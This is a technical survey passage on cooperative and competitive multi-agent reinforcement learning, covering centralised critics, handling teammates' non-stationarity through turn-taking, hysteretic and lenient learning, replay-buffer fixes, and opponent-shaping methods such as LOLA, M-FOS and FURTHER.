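McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*. Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates. Here, the learner controls some of the agents in a team, and the others follow fixed policies that it may not know. The number of each can change between episodes. Earlier methods gave the critic only the controlled agents' histories. McAlinden and colleagues ask whether the critic should also receive the other teammates' histories during training.

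They prove that neither choice biases the estimated advantage. If both methods use the same sampled rewards, the better-informed critic gives a lower variance for a particular history and action whenever

Cov(Q, V) > ½ Var(V)

Here Q is the value of that action and V is the critic's baseline. Both vary with what the uncontrolled teammates have seen and done. The condition holds when the action has a higher value in histories that are better for the team in general.

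Suppose a teammate finds a key in half of all episodes, and agent 1 doesn't know in which ones. With the key, the team earns 10 if agent 1 pushes and 8 if it doesn't. Without the key, the team earns 2 if agent 1 pushes and 0 if it doesn't. Agent 1 pushes half the time. A baseline that ignores the key is always 5, so the advantage of a push (reward minus baseline) is 5 with the key and −3 without it, a variance of 16. A baseline that includes the key is 9 with it and 1 without it, so the advantage of a push is always 1. The key adds noise to the sampled reward under either baseline, but the baseline that includes the key subtracts that noise.

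The same baseline can add noise to an action whose reward doesn't depend on the key. Suppose pushing still earns 10 or 2, but holding back always earns 4. A baseline that ignores the key is again 5, so holding back always scores −1. A baseline that includes the key is 7 or 3, so holding back scores −3 or 1, and its variance rises from 0 to 4. The variance for pushing falls by more, from 16 to 4, so the better-informed critic is still worth having overall.

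In the experiments of McAlinden and colleagues, critics with the additional histories matched or beat the others across a range of tasks, in both final reward and the amount of data needed. Their analysis assumes accurate critics, as Lyu and colleagues' analysis does. When a method mixes sampled rewards with the critic's own estimates of later rewards, the two critics also lead to different reward estimates, and McAlinden and colleagues say it is hard to prove which is noisier. The unfamiliar teammates never learn, so the experiments don't test whether observing them would help against non-stationarity that they cause.

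A baseline can also reduce the variance that communication adds to the policy gradient. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies methods whose decentralised critics exchange messages but whose actors do not communicate. It proves that the policy gradient in this setting has at least as much variance as under centralised training without communication. Subtracting a baseline that depends on the messages reduces this variance. In experiments on several tasks, combining this baseline with a change to how the critics learn lowered the variance and improved performance.

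A centralised critic can also do some of the averaging itself. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, study competitive games with hidden information, such as poker. PPO usually estimates advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the critic's errors over several steps of actual play. Fan and Farina show that these estimates are noisy even when the critic's value for every state is exact, because they depend on which actions the players happened to choose later.

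Fan and Farina use matching pennies as an example. The first player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, and the second player chooses heads or tails with equal probability without seeing the first coin. Heads and tails are equally good for the first player, so the advantage of either is 0. GAE, set to use the full outcome, gives 1 or −1 depending on the second player's choice. Fan and Farina's estimator, Q-boosting, uses a centralised critic with a value for each action and averages over all the actions the second player might have taken, so with an exact critic it gives 0 every time.

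During training, the program has every player's policy, so it can calculate the average directly. In medium-sized games, the method lowered exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response, by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives. In heads-up no-limit Texas Hold'em, it had a positive win rate against Slumbot, a strong poker program, without searching ahead during play.

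MAPPO, one of the alternatives, already has a centralised critic, so the gain over it came from using centralised information better rather than from centralisation itself. The gain may be smaller in cooperative tasks. Good play in games like poker has to stay random, so the noise from future actions never fades. But a cooperative team always has an optimal joint policy with no randomness, and as its agents approach such a policy, there is less of this noise to average away.

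## Keeping the environment steady without observing the others

A centralised critic needs the observations and actions of every agent, and these are not always available. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which can't share this information with every other car on the road in real time. By the policy-change bound, an agent's local process can't change more than the other agents' policies do, so agents can keep the environment steadier for one another by changing their policies less, or less often. If that isn't possible, a designer can make each learner less sensitive to the changes.

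### Taking turns

The simplest arrangement is to let one agent learn while the others keep their policies fixed. After a while, that agent freezes its policy and the next one starts learning.

Nekoei and colleagues give an example in which turn-taking works and simultaneous learning fails. Three agents estimate a hidden number x, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent gets its own reading yᵢ, equal to x plus independent noise of variance 0.5, and reports Kᵢyᵢ. The multiplier Kᵢ is the agent's whole policy. The team wants the average of the three reports to have the smallest possible mean squared error. Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives agent 1's best response to the other two:

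K₁ = 2 − (2/3)(K₂ + K₃)

The same rule holds for the other agents. The best multiplier for every agent is 6/7, or about 0.86, which reduces the error to 0.14.

Suppose all three multipliers start at 0, where the error is 1. If the agents respond simultaneously, each assumes the others will keep reporting 0, so each chooses 2. The average report is then far too large, and the error rises to 1.67. All three agents correct at once in each of the next rounds, choosing −0.67, then 2.89, then −1.85. The multipliers' distance from 6/7 grows by a third every round.

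If they take turns instead, agent 1 chooses 2, agent 2 then needs only 0.67, and agent 3 needs only 0.22. After five rounds the multipliers are 0.87, 0.93 and 0.80, and they keep approaching 6/7.

More observation wouldn't have helped the simultaneous learners, because each already responded perfectly to the others' exact multipliers. They failed because each of the three corrected the same error in full.

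If the agents in a team take turns switching to their best responses, and rewards are bounded, the team's expected reward converges. A turn can't lower the expected reward, because the agent could have kept its old policy, and the reward can't rise without limit. Nekoei and colleagues prove that the limiting policies are agent-by-agent optimal, meaning no agent can improve the result by changing only its own policy.

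Taking turns can still leave a team well short of its best result. In the Climb Game, agents that start at (u3, u3) and take turns changing their actions stop at a reward of 7, because both would have to switch at once to reach 11.

Taking turns is also slow. In a team of ten, each agent's policy is frozen for 90% of training. Agents with neural networks can't compute a best response directly, so each turn takes many small gradient steps.

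### Holding every policy still for a while

Agents don't have to take turns learning if they all keep their policies fixed over the same period. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) divides training into long exploration phases. Each agent sees the state and its own rewards but not the other agents' actions. During a phase, it runs ordinary Q-learning while following a fixed deterministic policy, except that with a small probability ρ it picks an action at random. No agent's policy changes during the phase, so each agent faces a stationary MDP and learns accurate values if the phase is long enough.

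At the end of the phase, each agent uses its table to check whether its policy is within a small tolerance of the best. If so, it keeps the policy. Otherwise it switches to one of the best policies with probability 1 − λ and keeps the old one with probability λ, which Arslan and Yüksel call inertia.

The matching game shows why inertia is needed. Suppose agent A plays its first action and agent B its second, so they earn nothing. Each learns that it should switch. If both always switched, they would swap actions after every phase and never match. With λ = 0.5, there is a 50% chance after each phase that exactly one of them switches, and then they match and stay matched.

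The random actions have to be rare because they are part of the environment that the other agents learn about. In Claus and Boutilier's three-action game with a penalty of 100, suppose the partner plays its first action except when it acts uniformly at random, which it does with probability ρ. The agent's first action is then worth 10 − 40ρ on average, and its second is worth about 0.67ρ. If ρ is above roughly 0.25, the agent will correctly learn that its second action is better and abandon a joint action worth 10.

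Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games. In such a game, agents starting from any deterministic joint policy can reach an equilibrium by switching, one at a time, to strictly better best responses. Team games are weakly acyclic because every such switch raises the shared reward and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Rock-paper-scissors is not, since it has no deterministic equilibrium.

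If the agents can get from any state to any other, and ρ and the tolerance are small enough, sufficiently long phases bring the probability of being at an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the agents settle permanently on one equilibrium, though it may be a poor one, as with turn-taking. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) develops a related algorithm that also uses exploration phases and independent learners, but is designed to find the team's best joint policy.

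Ozdaglar and colleagues describe the agents in Arslan and Yüksel's method as implicitly coordinated. The agents exchange no data, but they must all start and end their phases together, because a single agent that kept learning throughout would make the environment non-stationary for the others.

### Learning at different speeds

Nekoei and colleagues propose a compromise between agents learning in turns and learning simultaneously. At any time, one agent learns at a fast rate and the others at a slow one, and the fast rate passes to the next agent after a set number of training steps. Setting the slow rate to zero gives turn-taking, and setting it equal to the fast rate gives ordinary independent learning.

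They applied this compromise to independent Q-learning and independent PPO on 12 cooperative tasks, with five runs per setting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.40 for Q-learning and from 0.53 to 0.60 for PPO. Pure turn-taking with Q-learning sometimes did better than simultaneous learning, but it usually did worse than the compromise.

Some of the gain may come from tuning. The compromise has two learning rates and a switching period to adjust, so a search over settings has more chances to find a good result. Nekoei and colleagues checked this by giving independent Q-learning and its two-speed version 50 tuning trials each. The two-speed version still did better on seven of ten tasks. They do not prove that this version converges.

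Proofs exist for some competitive games, though the two learning speeds usually belong to different parts of the same agent. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a method in which each player updates its beliefs about the opponent's strategy quickly and its Q-values slowly. The stage game in each state then stays almost fixed while the players learn to play it.

The ratio between the two speeds has to grow without limit. If the step sizes on the nth visit to a state are 1/n⁰·⁶ for beliefs and 1/n⁰·⁹ for values, beliefs move about 8 times as fast as values after 1,000 visits and 63 times as fast after a million.

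If the game has two players with opposed rewards and they visit every state infinitely often, the beliefs converge to an equilibrium with probability 1. The players don't need to know that their rewards are opposed. Another version works even when they can't see each other's actions. Each player learns the values of its own actions quickly and the values of the states slowly, and play ends up near an equilibrium, with the distance depending on how much randomness the players keep in their choices.

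The proof relies on opposed rewards because a stage game with such rewards has only one equilibrium value. It also builds on fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action. Fictitious play can fail to converge in games without opposed rewards. In 2022, Ozdaglar and colleagues still listed teams with a shared reward as an open case for their method.

Two opponents can also learn at different speeds. Constantinos Daskalakis, Dylan Foster and Noah Golowich proved in 2020 that policy gradients converge in two-player zero-sum games if one player takes suitably smaller steps than the other. Ozdaglar and colleagues object that this requires the players to agree on who will learn more slowly, which would be odd for opponents.

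| What stays still or moves slowly | Games with a guarantee | Where learning ends |
|---|---|---|
| All agents but one, in turn | Teams | No agent can improve the result alone |
| All policies, during each phase | Weakly acyclic games, including teams | A deterministic equilibrium |
| All agents but one, at a slow rate, in rotation | None proved | Not known |
| Each player's value estimates | Two-player zero-sum games | At or near an equilibrium |
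| One of the two players | Two-player zero-sum games | Near an equilibrium |

### Forgiving a teammate's mistakes

All of these arrangements require some agreement among the agents. A learner can also cope with its teammates' changes on its own, by giving less weight to rewards that are lower than it expected. In a team, such rewards often occur only because a teammate was exploring or hadn't yet learned its part.

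Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced hysteretic Q-learning in 2007. It computes the usual difference between the new estimate and the old one,

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)

but uses two learning rates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ if δ is positive or zero
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + βδ if δ is negative

where β is smaller than α. Good surprises therefore raise an estimate faster than bad ones lower it.

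The Climb Game shows what this can achieve. When agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's action u1 earns 11, −30 or 0, and an ordinary independent learner values it at about −6.3. A hysteretic learner's estimate settles, apart from fluctuations, where the upward and downward pushes balance. If α is ten times β, the balance for u1 is

10(11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + Q

which gives Q = 6.7. The same calculation gives 3.3 for u2 and 5.4 for u3. Agent 2's values are 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2. Both agents now prefer u1, their half of the best joint action, although neither has seen what the other did.

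This optimism misleads the learner when the game itself is random. Suppose a joint action gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability. The same learner would value it at about 12.7, although its average reward is 7, and would prefer it to one that always gives 11. A hysteretic learner also adjusts slowly when a partner changes for the worse. If an action that used to give 10 now always gives 0, its estimated value halves after 7 trials with a learning rate of 0.1, but only after 69 with a rate of 0.01.

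Lenient learning deals with the first of these faults by letting the optimism fade. In the version that Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) use in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, each pair of state and action has a temperature T(s, a), which starts high and falls as the agent tries that action. When δ is negative, the learner skips the update with probability

1 − exp(−k T(s, a))

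where k is a constant. It makes all other updates in the normal way. When kT is 2, the learner ignores 86% of its disappointments, and when kT has fallen to 0.1, it ignores about 10%. By then its teammates should have finished most of their exploring, and the learner can average over whatever randomness remains. If the temperature falls too early, the agent starts to blame its own actions for mistakes that its teammates are still making.

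Neither method makes sense against an opponent. An opponent that finds a way to punish an action will go on doing so, and a forgiving learner will keep choosing that action.

### Repairing the replay buffer

A replay buffer creates a further problem for an independent learner, because the old transitions in it were recorded when the learner's partners behaved differently. Three fixes are common, and two of them come from *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017).

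**Marking the data by age.** The learner stores a "fingerprint" with each transition, such as the training iteration and exploration rate, and gives it to the value network as an extra input. In the door example, the network can then learn that a push succeeded 26% of the time in the early period and 82% in the late one, instead of 54% throughout. Unlike a table, a neural network can generalise from one period to the next if the partners' policies change smoothly.

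**Reweighting the data.** The learner weights each old transition by the probability that its partners would take the recorded actions now, divided by the probability that they would take them when the transition was recorded. Suppose the partner at the door used to push with probability 0.2 and now pushes with probability 0.9. An old transition in which it pushed gets a weight of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and one in which it didn't gets 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The weighted success rate is then 0.82, which is correct for the current partner.

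Reweighting needs a lot of data. By a standard formula for effective sample size, 1,000 old pushes with these weights are equivalent to about 250 new ones, or about 15 if there were three partners that had all changed this much. The method also requires the partners' actions and their policies at both times, so a learner that can't observe the others can't use it.

**Sampling the same episodes.** *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues, 2017) gives each agent its own buffer but trains all the agents on the same episodes at the same time. Suppose the buffers in the matching game contain some episodes in which both agents played their first action and some in which both played their second. If A's sample happens to favour the first kind and B's the second, the agents will learn to mismatch. If they train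 on the same sample, both will learn to favour the same action, though the data are as old as before. The paper combines this method with hysteretic learning.

In *A Case for Decentralized Model-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Niedziółka-Domański (2026) tries to handle changes in the other agents through a model that each agent learns for itself. The model predicts what will follow each of the agent's actions, and the agent picks the action whose predicted result looks best. When a partner changes, the agent's behaviour changes only as its model adjusts.

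In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, these agents overtook MADDPG in a team of three and did about as well in teams of four and eight. Independent deep Q-networks failed to learn the task with three or four agents. But besides having a model, these agents differ from Q-networks by learning values only from current experience, so the comparison doesn't show that slower reactions were the reason they did better. The model trains on a replay buffer, so it can still average over policies that the other agents no longer follow.

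### Why simultaneous learning can work in a team

The three agents with multipliers diverged because each moved all the way to its best response. Policy gradient methods take small steps, which can make simultaneous learning safe in a team. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) gave the argument for this in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*.

The probability of an episode is a product of terms for the environment and terms for the agents' policies. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and agent i's parameters ψᵢ appear only in the terms for agent i's own choices. The gradient of the team's expected reward J with respect to ψᵢ is then

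∇ᵢJ = E[ G Σ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

where G is the team's total discounted reward in the episode and the sum runs over its time steps. Inside the brackets there is only the shared reward and what agent i itself saw and did. Agent i can estimate its part of the gradient without observing anybody.

If the separate agents all learn from the same episodes at the same time, their REINFORCE updates are exactly the same as those of a central learner that adjusts all their parameters together. The central learner is a single agent in a fixed environment, so it converges to a local optimum under the usual conditions, and the separate agents therefore do too. Each agent's local process still drifts during training, but the drift comes from updates that together perform gradient ascent on a single objective. The equal-gradient theorem extends this reasoning to agents that use critics.

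The multiplier example shows the difference that small steps make. In it, moving part of the way towards the best response is the same as taking a gradient step. If all three agents start at 0 and move half of the way each time, their multipliers are 1, then 0.83, then 0.86. The agents are still learning simultaneously, and they start from the same point that led to divergence before.

The argument holds only if the agents share a reward and the episodes come from the current policies, which rules out an ordinary replay buffer. The argument also doesn't cover independent Q-learning, because that method doesn't follow the gradient of the team's reward.

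### How well independent learners do in practice

Independent PPO fits these conditions fairly well. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, De Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that it could match or beat leading methods with centralised training on StarCraft tasks, and suggested that it is robust to some kinds of non-stationarity. Amato's later comparison of independent PPO with MAPPO supports their findings.

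PPO's clipping may explain this, since it discourages large changes in any one policy. But small changes multiply across a team. If each of five agents makes its chosen action 1.2 times as likely, their joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely. Nekoei and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Mingfei Sun and others showing that steady improvement is guaranteed if the limits on each agent's policy changes are tight enough to keep the joint policy within bounds.

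Centralised critics had an advantage in the benchmark results that Nekoei and colleagues used. Their two-speed version of independent PPO closed 58% of the gap to the better of two methods with centralised critics on three StarCraft tasks, and between 16% and 30% on the other groups of tasks. Slowing the other agents therefore recovered part of the benefit of a centralised critic without giving any agent more information.

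The agents in the StarCraft experiments of De Witt and colleagues are "independent" only in that each acts on its own observations. They all share one policy network and one critic network, which learn from every agent's data. A car that can't send its data to other cars couldn't train this way. Sharing the networks also means that whatever one agent learns, its teammates learn in the same update, so their policies are less likely to diverge.

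Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, compared methods on four tasks, with five runs each and no tuning:

| Task | Shared networks? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, two players as a team | Yes | MAPPO did best, but independent Q-networks beat several centralised methods |
| Simple Reference, where each agent must tell the other its target | Yes | Independent Q-networks matched the centralised methods only when they had memory |
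| Pong, two opponents | Yes | Independent Q-networks came a close second to a method that models the opponent, and ahead of MAPPO and MADDPG |
| Simple Tag, three predators and one faster prey | No | Independent predators failed to cooperate, MADDPG's did slightly better, and MAPPO's did far better |

Independent learners did worst on the one task where agents didn't share networks. Lee and colleagues blame the lack of sharing for the predators' failure to cooperate. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAPPO's predators didn't share networks either. Each method's predators also trained against prey that used the same method, so the independent predators' low scores may partly reflect how well their prey learned to escape.

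The good results in Space Invaders and Pong may be due more to the games than to the methods. The two players in Space Invaders can't block each other and have little need to coordinate. In Pong, as Lee and colleagues note, a player can do well by watching the ball, whatever the opponent's policy is.

The predator–prey experiments of Atif and colleagues control for the opponents, because they include every pairing of methods. Two predators chased two prey on an 8 × 8 grid for 40,000 episodes, with ten runs per pairing. The table gives the average number of steps in an episode, which ended when the predators had caught both prey or after 200 steps:

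| Predators | Prey | Equal speeds | Fast predators | Fast prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 24.9 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| Centralised | Centralised | 48.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Centralised | Independent | 54.4 | 30.1 | 61.5 |
| Independent | Centralised | 113.2 | 71.4 | 96.4 |

Atif and colleagues emphasise the first two rows, where the independent pairing has much shorter episodes at every speed. But those rows differ in how both the predators and the prey learn. Independent predators were faster than centralised ones against independent prey, though they took about twice as long as centralised ones against centralised prey. Atif and colleagues attribute this reversal to a mismatch between how the two sides learn. The results don't show that independent predators are better in general.

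The centralised learners were also at a disadvantage. They had to evaluate 25 joint actions in each state, while an independent learner had to evaluate five actions in the same number of episodes. To choose an action, each agent then averaged the joint values over its teammate's possible actions. This discards much of the information in the joint table and can cause action shadowing.

### Agents that succeed without looking

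Agents may also score highly while having learned little about one another. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built a game in which four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose. The team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. The agents trained with independent PPO and did not share networks.

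Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" agents that received no observations. These scored 8.94 with a recurrent network, which has memory, and 9.23 without one. Agents that could see scored 9.97 and 9.59, respectively. The blind agents couldn't follow what their partners were doing, but they didn't need to, because all four agents had settled into regular patterns of action that the others could predict.

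Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed cycles, which started at a random point each episode. Every kind of team dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8, including those that could observe the other agents. The new partners weren't learning, so the environment was stationary. The remaining agents failed because their policies suited only the partners they had trained with.

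Independent learners can therefore end the non-stationarity by converging on a convention, without learning to cope with a partner that behaves differently. That is enough if the same team will always work together, but it is weak evidence that they can handle changing partners.

The networks could learn more than these brittle conventions. When Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside the cycling partners from the start, those with memory learned to recognise where each partner was in its cycle. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. These experiments used only independent PPO, so whether centralised critics would prevent such conventions is still open.

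Some popular benchmarks allow similar shortcuts. In MABrax, where several agents control the parts of one robot's body, blind agents still made real progress on some tasks. In two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other hints, agents without memory scored almost as well as agents with it. But memory made a large difference in a newer version of the StarCraft tasks, which has random starting positions and lets each unit see less.

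## Treating other agents' learning as part of the state

A partner's policy can change predictably. If the partner learns by a fixed rule, such as Q-learning with a constant learning rate, its current learning state and next experience determine how its policy will change. An agent learning alongside it can therefore include the partner's learning state in its own state representation.

Let θ stand for everything the other agents have learned and remembered. Let U(θ′ | θ, s, a, s′) be the probability that their learning rules turn θ into θ′ after joint action a leads from s to s′. Agent i then faces these transition probabilities:

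P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, θ) T(s, a, s′) U(θ′ | θ, s, a, s′)

The sum runs over the others' possible actions a₋ᵢ. This is the averaging formula for independent learners with one more factor. Its weights still change as the others learn, but only because θ changes, and θ is now part of the state. If U is fixed, the enlarged process is stationary and Markovian, so agent i solves an ordinary MDP.

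Including the partner's habits in the state also deals with the changing values that a centralised critic has to track. A joint push at the two-step door has different values early and late in learning, but these now belong to two different states.

### What the enlarged state has to contain

In the game with two Q-learners and a gate, agent 2 switched from A to B after two exploratory moves by agent 1 but not after one, although both histories seemed to end in the same state. Once agent 2's value table is part of the state, they end in different ones:

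| Agent 2's estimates for A and B | Agent 2's action | Does agent 1's usual action open the gate? | Estimates if agent 1 explores instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4.2 | A | Yes | 4.5 and 4.2 |
| 4.5 and 4.2 | A | Yes | 4.05 and 4.2 |
| 4.05 and 4.2 | B | No | 4.05 and 3.78 |

Agent 1 can now plan around agent 2's learning. The last row shows that a third exploratory move would bring agent 2 back to A, because B would also have given it less reward than it expected. Agent 1 could also keep agent 2 on A by spacing out its exploratory moves. If an open gate gives agent 2 a reward of 5, four ordinary episodes after the first exploratory move raise its estimate for A from 4.5 to 4.67. Another exploratory move then lowers the estimate to 4.205, still just above 4.2.

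Agent 2's policy alone would not have been enough, because it is "always A" in both of the first two rows. The state has to include whatever the learning rule keeps from one update to the next. For a deep Q-network, that means the replay buffer as well as the weights, since a transition stored long ago can still affect the next update.

The state must also include the other inputs to the update rule U. If agent 2's owner pays it a bonus that depends on the price of electricity, the price belongs in the state. The learning rate can shrink on a schedule if the state records how far the schedule has run. But if the owner replaces Q-learning with another algorithm halfway through, U changes and the process is non-stationary again.

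Even when all these conditions hold, agent 1 may not get enough experience. A partner that starts untrained and ends up competent may pass through each learning state only once, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires repeated visits. The designer can restart the partner's learning many times in a simulator, but usually can't do this with an opponent outside it.

### Learning how a strategy will move

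An early method of this kind is Hyper-Q, which Tesauro, in *Extending Q-Learning to General Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, designed for opponents whose learning rules are unknown. The learner adds an estimate y of the opponents' current strategy to the state. Instead of a single action, it chooses a whole mixed strategy x, which is a probability for each action. It draws an action from x, observes the reward r and the next state s′, forms a new estimate y′, and updates its table:

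Q(s, y, x) ← Q(s, y, x) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, y′, x′) − Q(s, y, x) ]

The maximum is over the agent's possible next strategies x′. The table records only which strategies tend to earn high rewards, now and later, against an opponent at y, and does not explicitly represent the opponent's learning rule.

Tesauro argues that this should work if the opponent's next strategy depends only on s, y and x. One such opponent sees x and shifts its own strategy slightly in the direction that raises its immediate payoff. Policy hill-climbing doesn't meet this condition, because it keeps a private value table and moves its strategy slightly towards the action with the highest value. Two hill-climbers with the same strategy but different tables can therefore move in different directions.

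In rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play earns 0 on average, Hyper-Q earned more than this against both opponents, especially the hill-climber. Surprisingly, it did better against the hill-climber when it estimated that opponent's strategy from recent actions than when it knew the true strategy. Tesauro had no explanation, but the recent actions may have contained some information about the hidden table that the true strategy leaves out.

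The method scales badly. Tesauro approximated each player's strategy by one of 325 grid points, so the table had 325 × 325 = 105,625 entries for a game with a single state. Adding a fourth action at the same spacing would require more than 8.5 million entries.

### Shaping the opponent's next update

If agent 1 knows its opponent's learning rule, it can calculate the next update instead of discovering its effects by trial and error. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA that does this for policy gradients. Write θ¹ and θ² for the two agents' policy parameters, and V¹ and V² for their expected returns. An ordinary learner, which they call naive, moves θ¹ along the gradient ∇₁V¹ as if θ² were fixed. A LOLA learner takes three steps:

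1. It predicts the opponent's next update, assuming that the opponent is naive: Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²), where η is the opponent's step size.
2. It estimates its own return after that update: V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).
3. It changes θ¹ to raise this estimate, treating the last factor, ∇₂V¹, as a constant:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ [ ∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V² ]

The added term multiplies how much agent 1 gains from a change in the opponent's policy by how much agent 1 can alter the opponent's update.

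The prisoner's dilemma shows what this term does. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever the opponent does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2.

Suppose the game repeats indefinitely and agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 reciprocates to a degree k, meaning that its probability of cooperating is higher by k after agent 2 cooperates than after agent 2 defects. Each extra act of cooperation then lowers agent 2's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 2k on average through agent 1's response, so agent 2's learning will increase q if k is above 0.5.

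A naive agent 1 lowers k, because reciprocating lowers its payoff by q per round. The LOLA term pushes k up by 2η(2 − k), where the factor 2 is the effect of k on agent 2's gradient and 2 − k is agent 1's gain per unit of q. If q and k are both 0.5 and η is 0.3, the term is 0.9 and the loss is 0.5, so agent 1 learns to reciprocate more.

In 50 runs of the repeated game with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive pairs. The LOLA pairs averaged a reward of −1.06 per round, close to the reward for full cooperation, while the naive pairs averaged −1.98.

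LOLA's prediction is wrong when the opponent is another LOLA learner, as in these runs. *COLA* (2022) calls such agents "arrogant" because each is updated as if it could shape the other without adapting in turn. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces the method's failures to agents that press forward on the assumption that the opponent will respond.

This leads to very low rewards in the game of chicken, where two drivers who both refuse to swerve get −100 each. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) found in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game, while pairs of naive learners averaged about 0.

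### Planning over many updates

LOLA accounts for only the opponent's next update. M-FOS, introduced by Lu and colleagues, covers the opponent's whole course of learning by treating it as a game, called the meta-game. At each step of the meta-game, the state consists of all agents' current policies, and the M-FOS agent chooses its policy for the next episode as its action. The agents play the episode, and the M-FOS agent's return is its reward for that step. The opponent then learns from the episode, which produces the next state.

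After 100 such steps in the matrix games, the program starts again with new random policies. A standard algorithm, either PPO or a genetic algorithm, trains the M-FOS agent to maximise its total reward over all 100 steps. Because of the restarts, the agent experiences an opponent's early learning many times instead of once. Because the opponents in these games update only from the current policies, the meta-game is an MDP.

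In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection faster than the learner could adjust.

When trained with a genetic algorithm, M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09. With PPO, the two scored almost the same, at −1.03 and −1.02.

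A fixed horizon can still make an agent give up too early. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore consider where everyone's learning eventually leads. Their active Markov game is a Markov game in which each agent also has an update function that changes its policy parameters after every step, based on its current parameters and the latest transition. The value function takes the other agents' parameters as input:

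v(s, θ₋ᵢ) = E[ Rᵢ(s, a) − ρ + v(s′, θ′₋ᵢ) ]

Here ρ is agent i's long-run average reward, so v measures how much more or less reward than average the agent will collect from this point on. There is no discount factor. The agents' policies may converge or keep cycling. Kim and colleagues prove that the long-run pattern doesn't depend on the starting point if every agent's updates include noise that fades over time and every state and policy remains reachable from every other.

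In one test, Kim and colleagues ran their method, FURTHER, in a repeated game in which two players want to meet at a concert but prefer different composers. The opponent was a Q-learner whose initial estimates favoured Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the opponent's estimate for Stravinsky had fallen far enough for it to switch to Bach. After that, FURTHER earned 2 per round.

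An agent that discounts later rewards may not wait so long. If meeting at Stravinsky gave it a reward of 1 per round and γ were 0.9, waiting would be worthwhile only if the opponent gave in within six rounds.

In simulated sumo matches between four-legged robots, FURTHER won 60.6% of the time against LILI, which also models its opponent's learning but discounts later rewards. It won 63.9% of the time against MASAC, which has a centralised critic and ignores the opponent's learning. Kim and colleagues object that methods with centralised critics train each agent as if the others will keep their present policies, which is what an on-policy value assumes.

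### Inferring the learning state from behaviour

Opponents seldom reveal their parameters, so an agent usually has to infer them from what it observes. The problem is then a POMDP, in which the hidden state includes the other agents' learning. (MADDPG's models of other agents' policies solve only part of it, since they estimate how the others act now and not how they will change.)

In the gate game, agent 1 can't tell from agent 2's latest action whether agent 2's estimate for A is 5 or 4.5, but it can tell by remembering its own exploratory moves. More generally, someone who knew an agent's learning rule, its starting values and everything that had happened to it, including any random choices in its updates, could reconstruct its learning state. A long enough history can therefore substitute for a learning state that can't be observed directly.

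Inferring another agent's parameters from its behaviour loses some information. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin they collect, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Pairs of LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate them, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

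*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) explains that M-FOS can use past play as its state instead of estimating parameters, if past play represents the policies well enough. In this form, M-FOS scored 44.26 in the Coin Game against a PPO learner, which scored −24.62.

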